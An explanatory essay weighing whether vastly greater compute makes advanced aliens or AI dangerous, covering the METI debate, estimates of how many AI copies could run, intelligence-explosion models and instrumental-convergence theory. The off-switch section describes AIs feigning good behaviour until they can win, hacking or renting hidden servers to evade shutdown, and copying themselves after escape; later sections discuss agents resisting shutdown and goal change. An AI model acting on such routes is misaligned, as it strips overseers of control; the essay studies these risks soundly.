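# Does vastly greater computing power make a more advanced civilisation dangerous?

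## What is the argument from greater computing power to danger?

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation an agent can run. Engineers measure it in operations or in operations per second. Much of the worry about advanced AI, and about contact with extraterrestrials, starts from a gap in computing power or in technology generally. The argument is that an agent that can out-calculate us by a wide enough margin could overpower us, and probably would. This inference has several steps, although many people find it close to self-evident, and the evidence for them comes from fields as different as computer science, game theory and the history of colonial conquest.

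Here, a superior agent is any civilisation, group or AI system whose computing power and technology far exceed those of the party it meets. We are the weaker party in the cases people worry about. "Power" on its own means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including outcomes that others resist. A supercomputer that only forecasts the weather has enormous computing power but almost no power in this sense.

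A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Money is an instrumental goal for most people. The distinction matters here because a superior agent could harm us without any ill will, simply because we have something it can use. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not want it to have, whether or not it is malicious.

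With those terms the argument goes as follows:

1. A superior agent has far more computing power than we have.
2. That advantage lets it overpower us.
3. It has reasons to use that ability against us.
4. Nothing stops it: it has no interest in dealing with us instead, it is not so indifferent that it leaves us alone, its values do not forbid the harm, and we cannot deter it.
5. So the superior agent is dangerous to us.

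The first premise is nearly true by definition, adding only that such an agent exists and that we meet it. The second concerns means, the third motive and the fourth restraint. The third and fourth are separate because an agent can have some reason to take what we own and a stronger reason not to. Few defenders would call any of premises 2 to 4 certain, and the uncertainty compounds. Someone who gives each of them an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier premises are true, should give all three together about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

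### Being able to harm and being likely to

Premises 1 and 2 establish an ability and nothing more. The parents of a newborn could kill it at any hour of the day, and the gap in strength and understanding between them is about as wide as gaps get, yet hardly any parents do. For deliberate harm the point fits on one line:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{able})$$

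If we grant the first two premises, the first factor is 1, but the second factor, the chance that an agent with the ability goes on to use it, could still be anything from 0 to 1. This is easy to miss because people use "dangerous" both for what could cause harm and for what is likely to. For example, they call a chemical dangerous because of the harm it could do, and a stretch of road dangerous because accidents keep happening there.

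In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) makes the same distinction for AI. He separates a capability claim (AI may grow from today's narrow systems into something intelligent enough to do humanity serious damage, on purpose or by accident) from a value claim (its values may not match ours). He also sets out a position on which premise 3 follows from premise 2. He draws on a game-theoretic paper by Yasser (2020), from which he concludes that "If a civilization can destroy another, it will", and the motive is fear of being struck first. Naudé calls his own paper a thought experiment and warns that such reasoning may project human habits onto minds that evolution did not shape.

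### Hawking's warning and the dispute over messages

The extraterrestrial version is older, and its best-known proponent was the physicist Stephen Hawking. In a 2010 Discovery Channel documentary, which Heussner (2010) covered for ABC News in *Stephen Hawking*, he compared a visit from aliens to Columbus's landing in America. He imagined them as nomads looking for planets to conquer and colonise, limited only by how much power they could harness. He meant energy, perhaps the output of a whole star, rather than computing power. Five years later, at the launch of a new search for alien signals, he emphasised age. Live Science's *Stephen Hawking* quotes him as saying that a civilisation that read one of our messages might be billions of years ahead of us and "may not see us as any more valuable than we see bacteria". Such a civilisation would barely notice us, so its motive would differ from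 that of the nomads, who want something we have.

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, argue that any civilisation we come across should be ahead of ours. Humans have had radio for only about a century, a very short time in a planet's history, so the other civilisation has probably been around much longer. Even a younger one would have to be ahead of us in the relevant respect, since it would have managed interstellar contact and we have not. We would almost certainly lose a fight. They conclude that contact would go according to the aliens' desires, whatever those are, so they accept premise 2 but leave premises 3 and 4 entirely open. Moskowitz (2010), in *Do We Dare Let Aliens Know We're Here?*, similarly summarises Hawking as saying that the aliens would "probably" have the ability to eradicate us and "possibly"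 the motive.

Astronomers had a practical reason to care about this danger, because some of them had tried to contact other civilisations. Deliberately sending messages to possible civilisations elsewhere is called METI (messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence), while searching for their signals is called SETI. In 1974 Frank Drake used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to beam 1,679 bits at a star cluster about 21,000 light years away. The bits decode into a crude picture that includes a human figure, DNA and a map of the solar system. According to the radio astronomer Emma Chapman in Central Florida Public Media's *What comes next?* (2026), the broadcast angered quite a few people because nobody had given permission for it.

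The quarrel over transmitting to aliens peaked in October 2006, when the SETI committee at an astronautical congress in Valencia passed a resolution that let people transmit without international consultation. Michael Michaud, a former diplomat who had helped write the first rules on what to do after a detection, and John Billingham, who had led NASA's search, resigned from the committee in protest, according to Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* (2017). Their side's case relies on what aliens would be able to do to us. John Gertz, a former chair of the SETI Institute's board, concedes that nobody knows whether aliens are hostile, friendly or keen to trade, but adds that if they are hostile "their abilities to do us harm can be absolute".

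Zaitsev, in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, describes the purpose of METI as telling our neighbours that they are not alone. Douglas Vakoch, who founded the organisation METI International, treats a transmission as an experiment to find out whether a message elicits a reply, as *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) notes. On the danger, supporters of METI answer that hostile aliens would gain little by coming, because the expense of the trip would far exceed the value of anything they could carry home. Seth Shostak, a SETI Institute astronomer, compared it to paying $60,000 for shipping on a book. Supporters also argue that it is too late to hide, because radio and television signals have been leaking into space for decades. Shostak estimated in 2010 that an antenna the size of Chicago could pick up the leakage from a few hundred light years away, and he thinks any society able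 to send warships here would own such antennas.

Billingham and a co-author disputed the numbers. They argued that the antenna would strain even an advanced civilisation and would have to point our way for unrealistically long periods. Even the deliberate message that a large radio telescope in Crimea sent in 1999 would be readable only out to 19 light years by an array with a square kilometre of collecting area. The disagreement exposes a problem for Hawking's side, because the further ahead of us the aliens are, the more we have to fear from them but the less we gain by keeping quiet, since they have probably noticed us already. The astrophysicist Martin Rees made roughly this reply to Hawking at the 2015 launch.

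Neither camp has evidence about what aliens want. SETI Institute's *Are aliens hostile?* admits this in a reply to Hawking, and remarks that in any Darwinian system some will profit from aggression. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) frames the decision to send messages using two quantities: $C$, the total financial cost of sending them, and $p_d \langle M \rangle$, the total value that sending them would realise. Engineers can estimate the first. The second may be positive or negative, depending on whether contact would do humanity net good or net harm, which the paper argues is fundamentally undecidable. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) finds that attitudes to METI generally reflect a person's prior view of whether alien attention would help or hurt, and Vakoch has likened the debate to an ink blot test.

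Policy has tended towards caution. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) agrees with Hawking and calls for a moratorium on METI until there is an international consensus. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'UFO Files' Spark Action as 1,000 Scientists Issue Strict Warning* (2026), the International Academy of Astronautics published new rules in June 2026 against answering a confirmed alien signal before international consultation. The argument about motive has changed little. Michaud still urges caution because we cannot know how aliens would react. Bill Diamond, who heads the SETI Institute, told Central Florida Public Media that a civilisation which had survived its own technology would probably have become benevolent in doing so.

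Most people in this dispute argue from a single imagined encounter, a habit that Baum and colleagues set out to break. They sorted a broad range of contact scenarios by their effect on humanity:

- **Beneficial:** a friendly civilisation sends advice on how to avoid a technological catastrophe.
- **Neutral:** we pick up stray broadcasts from a distant planet, decode them, find old television shows and military chatter, and the public loses interest.
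- **Harmful:** a civilisation that is spreading as fast as it sustainably can uses up Earth's resources and destroys us if we get in the way.

Baum and colleagues describe many harmful scenarios, which they divide into intentional and unintentional harm. Visitors might, for instance, carry a disease without wishing us any ill. The numbered argument doesn't cover such accidents, since they require no reason to harm us, and they would add to whatever probability of harm it yields. Intentional harm need not be selfish. An impartial civilisation that valued our lives as much as its own might still conclude that our resources would support more lives without us. Baum and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios, and they caution that the number of harmful ones doesn't measure the risk.

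### The argument in the AI literature

With AI, people would build the superior agent themselves. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to shape this branch of the argument. Both are associated with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Bostrom also coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, for an event that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Omohundro thought the risk of disaster justified acting early. In a 2008 passage that Naudé quotes, he wrote that the consequences are so large that the work is urgent "even if there is only a small chance of it happening".

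The philosopher Susan Schneider combined the two settings in a 2016 essay for Nautilus. She suggested that the most advanced aliens may themselves be superintelligent AI, the successors of biological species, perhaps using matter across a whole galaxy for computation. Such an AI would be the clearest case of the superior agent in the numbered argument. Schneider writes that a truly advanced civilisation would likely have no interest in us, but that one hostile civilisation among millions could be catastrophic, and she therefore opposes METI. If a million civilisations could reach us and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the chance that at least one would attack is about 63 per cent. The figure of a million civilisations is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether there is even one.

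Holden Karnofsky goes further and treats ability alone as enough to shift the burden of proof. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, sets aside why AI systems would attack and argues only that they could win, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He recaps what Bostrom called cognitive superpowers, such as hacking software across the world, manipulating people and designing new weapons. He then argues that AI with merely human-level skills would be enough, because he estimates that whoever built it could run several hundred million copies. He thinks anyone who accepts this should already be worried, before any analysis of the AI's goals. In his view, if we are going to create something that could end civilisation if it tried, we should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous.

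This claim is about where to start when we know little about motive. It assumes that we have no good grounds for presuming goodwill. We trust parents with newborns because we have seen a great many parents, whereas things able to end civilisation are, as Karnofsky notes, rare. Diamond's view that advanced societies outgrow aggression would answer his question, if it is true and carries over to machines. The claim also assumes that the stakes are so lopsided that even a modest chance of losing everything justifies worry. It fits AI better than aliens, because people can decide not to build a machine until someone has shown it to be safe, but they have no such choice about whether extraterrestrials exist. Even if all of this holds, it only gives a reason for precaution, which is a weaker conclusion than the "probably would" of the original inference.

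The argument also needs premise 2 to be true in a strong form. Karnofsky acknowledges this. He expects nearly any conversation about AI to involve misunderstanding if the other person doesn't believe AI could defeat all of humanity combined.

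## Does more computing power let an agent overpower others?

Computing power can threaten others only when software turns it into something useful, such as a plan, a discovery or a convincing email. People who think computing power brings power over others therefore expect this to happen in steps. Computers would run artificial workers, which would do research and earn money, and this would bring more computers, better weapons and machines that can act in the physical world. Writers on AI have worked out these steps in the most detail, because they can put rough prices on the early ones.

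AI developers use compute mainly for training, the long calculation that produces a model, and for inference, the calculation needed each time somebody uses the model. Engineers count both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. More training compute has tended to make models more capable. More inference compute lets developers run more copies, run copies faster, or give each copy longer to work on a problem.

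### Superior intelligence and superior numbers

Bostrom's account depends on how well a system thinks. A system that is good at AI research designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until the result far exceeds people at nearly everything. In Karnofsky's summary, such a system could make plans better than any human could imagine, and would know not to attempt a takeover that people might detect and stop. It could start with very little and still win. But nobody has observed such a system, so nobody can check how far intelligence makes up for a lack of money, soldiers and factories.

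Karnofsky's own argument relies on the number of AIs, and he assumes only that each has the skills of a capable professional working remotely. He compares the AIs to a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are and growing fast, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those people, and therefore about a similar number of AIs.

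In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes AI that is both highly intelligent and numerous as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. He believes this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and he treats whether it would choose to as a separate question.

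The country of AIs that Amodei imagines also takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Extra copies help when a job splits into parts that can be done at the same time, but only faster thinking shortens a job in which each step depends on the last. A government that takes a week to agree on its response to a crisis would face an opponent that had put ten weeks of thought into its next move. Amodei adds that having to wait for the physical world or for other software may limit this advantage.

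### How many copies could a developer run?

Karnofsky published his estimate in 2022. A developer that has just trained a human-level system still has the computers it used for training, and it can switch them over to running copies. The number of copies it can run for a year is

$$N = \frac{C}{r \times T} = \frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3 \times 10^{8}$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $r$ is the FLOP one copy uses per second, and $T$ is the number of seconds in a year. The answer is about 300 million copies, or more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces.

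Both inputs are guesses about a system that might exist around 2036, and Karnofsky adapted them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that running the system takes a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate, and that training it takes ten times her central estimate of what will be available in 2036. Each choice raises the answer tenfold. He says using her central assumptions throughout would make the answer even larger, but for a later date.

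In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Dividing that by Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy gives only about 160,000 copies running for a year. The Grok 4 figure is itself uncertain. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and cost $490 million, but warns that it relies on public statements from xAI that are often vague. Other companies may have trained larger models without disclosing enough to estimate their size.

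The computing power needed to run a digital worker is even less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* bases its estimate on tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. A digital worker that matches the pace of human thought, about 380 words a minute, needs some 240,000 tokens for an eight-hour day. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens, or as many as 8 million over an eight-hour day. The table applies these estimates to Grok 4's training compute. Every copy in it works round the clock, so it completes three eight-hour days of work every 24 hours.

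| Compute | Cost of running one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{30}$ FLOP, Karnofsky's assumption | $10^{14}$ FLOP per second | about 300 million |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, Grok 4 | $10^{14}$ FLOP per second | about 160,000 |
| Same | $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, an estimate for the human brain | about 16,000 |
| Same | GPT-5 at its cheapest: 100 billion FLOP per token, 240,000 tokens a day | about 19 million |
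| Same | GPT-5 at its dearest: 600 billion FLOP per token, 8 million tokens a day | about 95,000 |

Changing only the assumed computing power needed to run each AI changes the estimated number of workers by a factor of more than a thousand. Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI had for running models in 2025 could support 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Those workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do, so they are not yet the human-level professionals in Karnofsky's argument.

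The division does show fairly reliably that training takes vastly more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trains a human-level system this way will be able to run many copies at once. At today's scale, there would probably be as many copies as people in a city, or at most in a mid-sized country. The number of copies possible on a given budget is also rising fast. Luke Emberson and David Roodman find, in a report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Two more years at that rate would turn 160,000 copies into 27 million on the same budget. Training compute has also grown about fivefold a year. At that pace it would go from Grok 4's level to Karnofsky's $10^{30}$ in under five years, although the power supply may run short first.

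In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, published on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. They put little weight on such counts, because they doubt that one running copy of an AI will ever be much like one person. They think the hard part is getting a computer to do something at all, and that doing it in bulk follows soon after. If so, once an AI could take over with a million copies, it will soon have a million copies.

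### From thinking to research

A population of 160,000 AI copies could not outvote or outfight humanity by numbers alone, though much smaller forces with better technology have conquered large societies. It would be roughly 16 times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts on the order of 10,000 people. It could therefore dominate AI research first, and success there would make every copy smarter or cheaper to run. Better software can be installed on existing computers straight away, whereas better chips must first be manufactured.

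*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates the growth of AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers it would take to match what all AI systems contribute. It estimates that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency with which models use it grows about tenfold, so AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year. Once AI research effort matches human effort, total effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

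More research effort doesn't bring proportionally more discoveries, because the easy ones come first and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. After correcting for both effects, the paper estimates that a century's worth of technological progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten million-fold in the decade after parity, which would be enough even if the 600-fold estimate were far too low.

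The calculation treats research as thinking, but a lot of research consists of waiting for experiments. More analysis cannot shorten a ten-year drug trial to a month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers three replies. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could advance fast enough to make up for slower ones. Simulations and old data could replace some experiments, and researchers with more time to think could plan the rest far better. The paper then raises the required growth from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to cover what these replies leave out. That tenfold allowance is a judgement rather than a measurement, but on the paper's projections the conclusion would still hold even if the allowance were a thousand times too small.

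AI research has the same problem, because new methods need testing and the tests themselves use compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily thinking can replace research compute, using a number called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is high, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is near zero, progress depends on whichever input is scarcer:

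$$\text{progress} \approx \min(\text{thinking}, \text{compute for experiments})$$

with each input measured in suitable units. The paper's baseline model finds that the two are strong substitutes. An alternative model, which allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, puts $\sigma$ at about zero. The data can't yet settle which is right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

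If the need to run experiments limits progress, a superior agent's lead in compute becomes more valuable, because its rivals cannot make up for their lack of hardware by reasoning better. This bottleneck is usually cited as an argument against rapid self-improvement, which holds for an AI that is clever but short of hardware. A superior agent, by definition, has more hardware than anyone else.

Diminishing returns are harder to answer. For AI research to keep speeding up without new hardware, each doubling of effort has to yield at least a doubling of performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold gain, progress fades almost immediately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives roughly even odds that this acceleration would sustain itself. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects models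 to become central to their own development, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. On that view, adding compute and agents to a problem brings more loss and repetition. Both views allow for large gains, but linear progress would give everyone else more time to respond.

### From research to money and machines

An AI that does useful work can earn money. Epoch AI puts the cost of debugging some code at $50 to $100 for an hour of a software engineer's time, and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. Karnofsky expects AIs to reinvest such earnings in rented computers, either through human partners or by posing as ordinary customers. He expects them to end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. An AI can also pay for physical work, since a person will follow instructions from an employer they have never met.

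Machines take longer. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China, but usually takes two years or more in most Western countries. The supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, is the next constraint and currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. Drone production is easier to scale up. The world already makes about 16 million drones a year, and 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable by the end of 2030.

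That is fast by industrial standards but very slow for an agent that thinks ten times faster than we do. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots, so an AI in charge might finish sooner than they estimate. But intelligence doesn't shorten every step, because someone still has to install and test the machinery.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI need not build an industrial base, because we have already built one. It could use our computers and take control of our industrial machines. Existing robots could build better robot factories, and existing DNA synthesis laboratories could help it develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed us. An AI can certainly get the use of a data centre, often just by paying for it. Taking over a whole supply chain is harder, because that includes mines, ports, power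 stations and the people who repair them, and all of it has to keep running throughout any conflict. Until the AI has replaced those workers, destroying human society would also destroy its supplies, which gives people something to bargain with.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more basic objection that talk of "superintelligence" confuses two parts of intelligence, capability and power (*AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A system might be capable of running an electricity grid but have no power over the grid until its operator connects the system. They expect people and organisations to stay mostly in control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing AI. They have since argued in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that their thesis holds even for AI that improves itself.

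Karnofsky answers that people will connect AI to real-world systems because doing so is profitable. He expects companies to use huge numbers of AIs throughout the economy, including in high-level decisions, and perhaps to let them operate robots and military drones. In that case, people would give AI much of its power, and it would not have to seize it. The two sides therefore disagree less about what AI could do than about how carefully people will hand over control when a less careful competitor stands to gain. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the handover is a human decision, but a long series of decisions that each seem sensible could still lead to a handover that nobody can reverse.

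### Off switches and rivals

Computers have off switches, and people control nearly all of them. Karnofsky concedes this would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of AIs could get round the problem. AIs that meant to revolt would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as rebels do in human civil wars. In the meantime, they would look for somewhere safe from shutdown. They might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or hack a company's servers and make the machines appear to be doing the company's work. Once the AIs could hurt an attacker from such a base, governments might hesitate to touch it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

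He also considers a more cautious world that allows human-level AI on only a few machines. If one AI escaped, it could hack or rent some of the many other computers and copy itself. He uses Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere" to describe this world.

These scenarios show that an off switch could fail, but not how often it would. Karnofsky calls them speculative, and he assumes that the AIs want to overthrow us and will coordinate to do it. Identical copies share the same flaws, so a developer that catches one preparing a hidden base learns something about all the others. His scenarios look most plausible where nobody is monitoring the AIs, and where the AIs are better at computer security than the people guarding them.

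Rivals may be a stronger check than off switches. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges for the first two overlap so much that either could have been ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, and these five leading developers together probably used less than half.

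OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use, so in principle its owners could cut them off. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Leads in capability have also been short. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, only six to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks.

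Karnofsky also replies to the balance-of-power argument. If AIs everywhere have different goals from ours and will cooperate with each other, it doesn't help us that many companies own them, because what matters is the total resources of AIs compared with those of humans. The superior agent would then be the world's AI systems acting together, so no single company or model would need to be far ahead. But AIs belonging to rival companies and governments would need a reason to side with each other against their owners, and more computing power doesn't give them one. Without that cooperation, one developer's AI would have to defeat other AIs as well as people.

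### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems have got much better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For GPT-4, released in 2023, that length was about three and a half minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, and says that the length has been doubling roughly every four months. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so nobody knows how far beyond that the best models can go. Success half the time is a low standard for a takeover, where one failed step could expose the whole attempt.

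AI also does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress because researchers sometimes make progress by deleting them. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Epoch AI reports that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month, but that is a measure of research input and gives little information about the results.

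These figures are much better evidence for the early conversions than for the late ones. Compute already produces skilled labour, and some of that labour goes into making better AI. We can't tell from the figures whether a population of AIs could run a supply chain or win a war.

### When a lead becomes decisive

A lead in compute is decisive only if it lasts long enough for the leader to gain an advantage that rivals can't undo. Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months. If total compute grows at the same pace, a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute will reach the leader's present level in about 18 months. That is enough time to build a first wave of robot factories in China but probably not in most of the West. The leader would need less time if it could do its damage through software or existing weapons, and more if it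 had to replace human industry first.

The leader also needs hardware that nobody else can switch off and skills that address whatever limits its progress in the conflict. An agent that has run out of gearboxes, for example, would gain little from a thousand extra copies of a brilliant programmer. Other powerful computers must be too few to stop the leader, or must be used to help it.

An AI that starts on rented chips has to acquire its own factories, power supply and computers while people can still intervene. An old extraterrestrial civilisation would have had all of these long before we met. Its computers would be out of our reach, and we would have nothing comparable. Distance might still protect us, but such a civilisation is much more likely to be able to overpower us than an AI that depends on us for electricity.

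## Would an agent with unknown goals seek power over others?

An agent that could overpower us would still need a reason to do it. Nobody knows what an extraterrestrial civilisation would want, or can be sure what a future AI would want, so writers who expect conflict have looked for a reason that doesn't depend on any particular goal. They argue that power helps with almost every goal. An agent that wants to cure diseases would do better with more resources and fewer people in the way, and so would one that wants to carve a logo on the Moon.

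Omohundro (2008) argues that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous without very careful design. Its goal gives it no reason to dislike people, but it can't win games after they switch it off, and extra computing power would help it win more. Omohundro expects nearly all self-improving systems to protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies "drives", and thinks they will appear unless designers counteract them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes the extreme case of efficiency, in which systems try to make every joule of energy and every atom count towards their goals.

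In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to fill in tax returns, but most do it because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of other things they want. In his own statement of instrumental convergence, he predicts that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because those goals are useful in such a wide range of situations.

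Survival is useful for most goals, because an agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal. An agent also has reason to keep the same goal, because if somebody changed it, the agent would stop working towards the old one. Bostrom thinks keeping the same goal matters even more than survival to software, which can copy itself from machine to machine. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that deliberately comes to value keeping its promises, and lets others verify the change, so that they will make deals with it.

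### Can a very intelligent agent want anything at all?

Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. This makes instrumental convergence much more worrying than it would be if high intelligence led to good goals. A superintelligent machine could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

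The main philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that knowing them would lead it to act well. Bostrom has several replies. If David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, an agent could know every moral truth and not care. If Hume was wrong, an agent might still have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. Or it might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths.

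Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is narrower than being reasonable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with a normal concern for his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning how to satisfy it.

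These replies work, but they defend only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom says this in a footnote and adds that the orthogonality thesis does not mean it is easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent whatever goal we like. The thesis also leaves open whether greater intelligence tends to improve an agent's values.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, raises two other doubts. Most of our technology works without wanting anything, and he sees no obvious reason why clever technology should be different. And if we train an AI for a particular task, it seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to want some random thing. He sets both doubts aside to test the rest of the argument, but the second is important because our not knowing an agent's goals doesn't mean they were chosen at random. Bostrom himself points out that extraterrestrials would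 have evolved, so we could expect them to care about things like food, injury, predators and protecting their young, and perhaps about loyalty and reputation if they were social. He thinks an AI could be far stranger.

### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

For years the case for instrumental convergence consisted of examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave it a formal theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent as moving step by step between a finite number of states. Each state gives a reward, and the reward function, which lists these rewards, represents the agent's goals. An optimal policy is a plan that collects as much reward as possible over time.

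Power, in their model, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they take many possible reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent could do from that state under each, and average the results:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V_R^*$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$, and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot control it. The number $\gamma$ measures the agent's patience, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as patience increases. Suppose every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that leads only to itself, such as permanent shutdown, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two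 states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The claim that power-seeking is optimal for "most reward functions" is based on counting the ways to assign the same set of values to different outcomes. Suppose a patient agent must end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and these outcomes are worth 3, 1 and 0 to it, in some order. There are six possible orders. Being switched off is worth 3 in only two of them, and in the other four the best plan is to stay on. With a hundred rooms, being switched off would be the best outcome in only one of every 101 arrangements.

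Turner and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a relabelled copy of the other's options. Then, for any initial rewards, at least as many shuffles of those rewards favour the part with more options as favour the part with fewer. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single option, so most shuffles make avoiding shutdown optimal.

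Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at everybody else's expense. Their theorem also covers only agents that plan perfectly, which no trained AI does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes that condition to cover any decision-maker that can be directed at different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function used in training. To the extent that trained systems optimise the reward they were trained on, they should therefore tend to seek power under most settings.

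In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to this way of counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each of them, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, its options include a copy of everything available elsewhere, and the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that were a good prediction, designers would have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is a bad one, because any sensible agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. The theorem still holds, but it is hard to take "most reward functions" to mean "most agents we are likely to meet".

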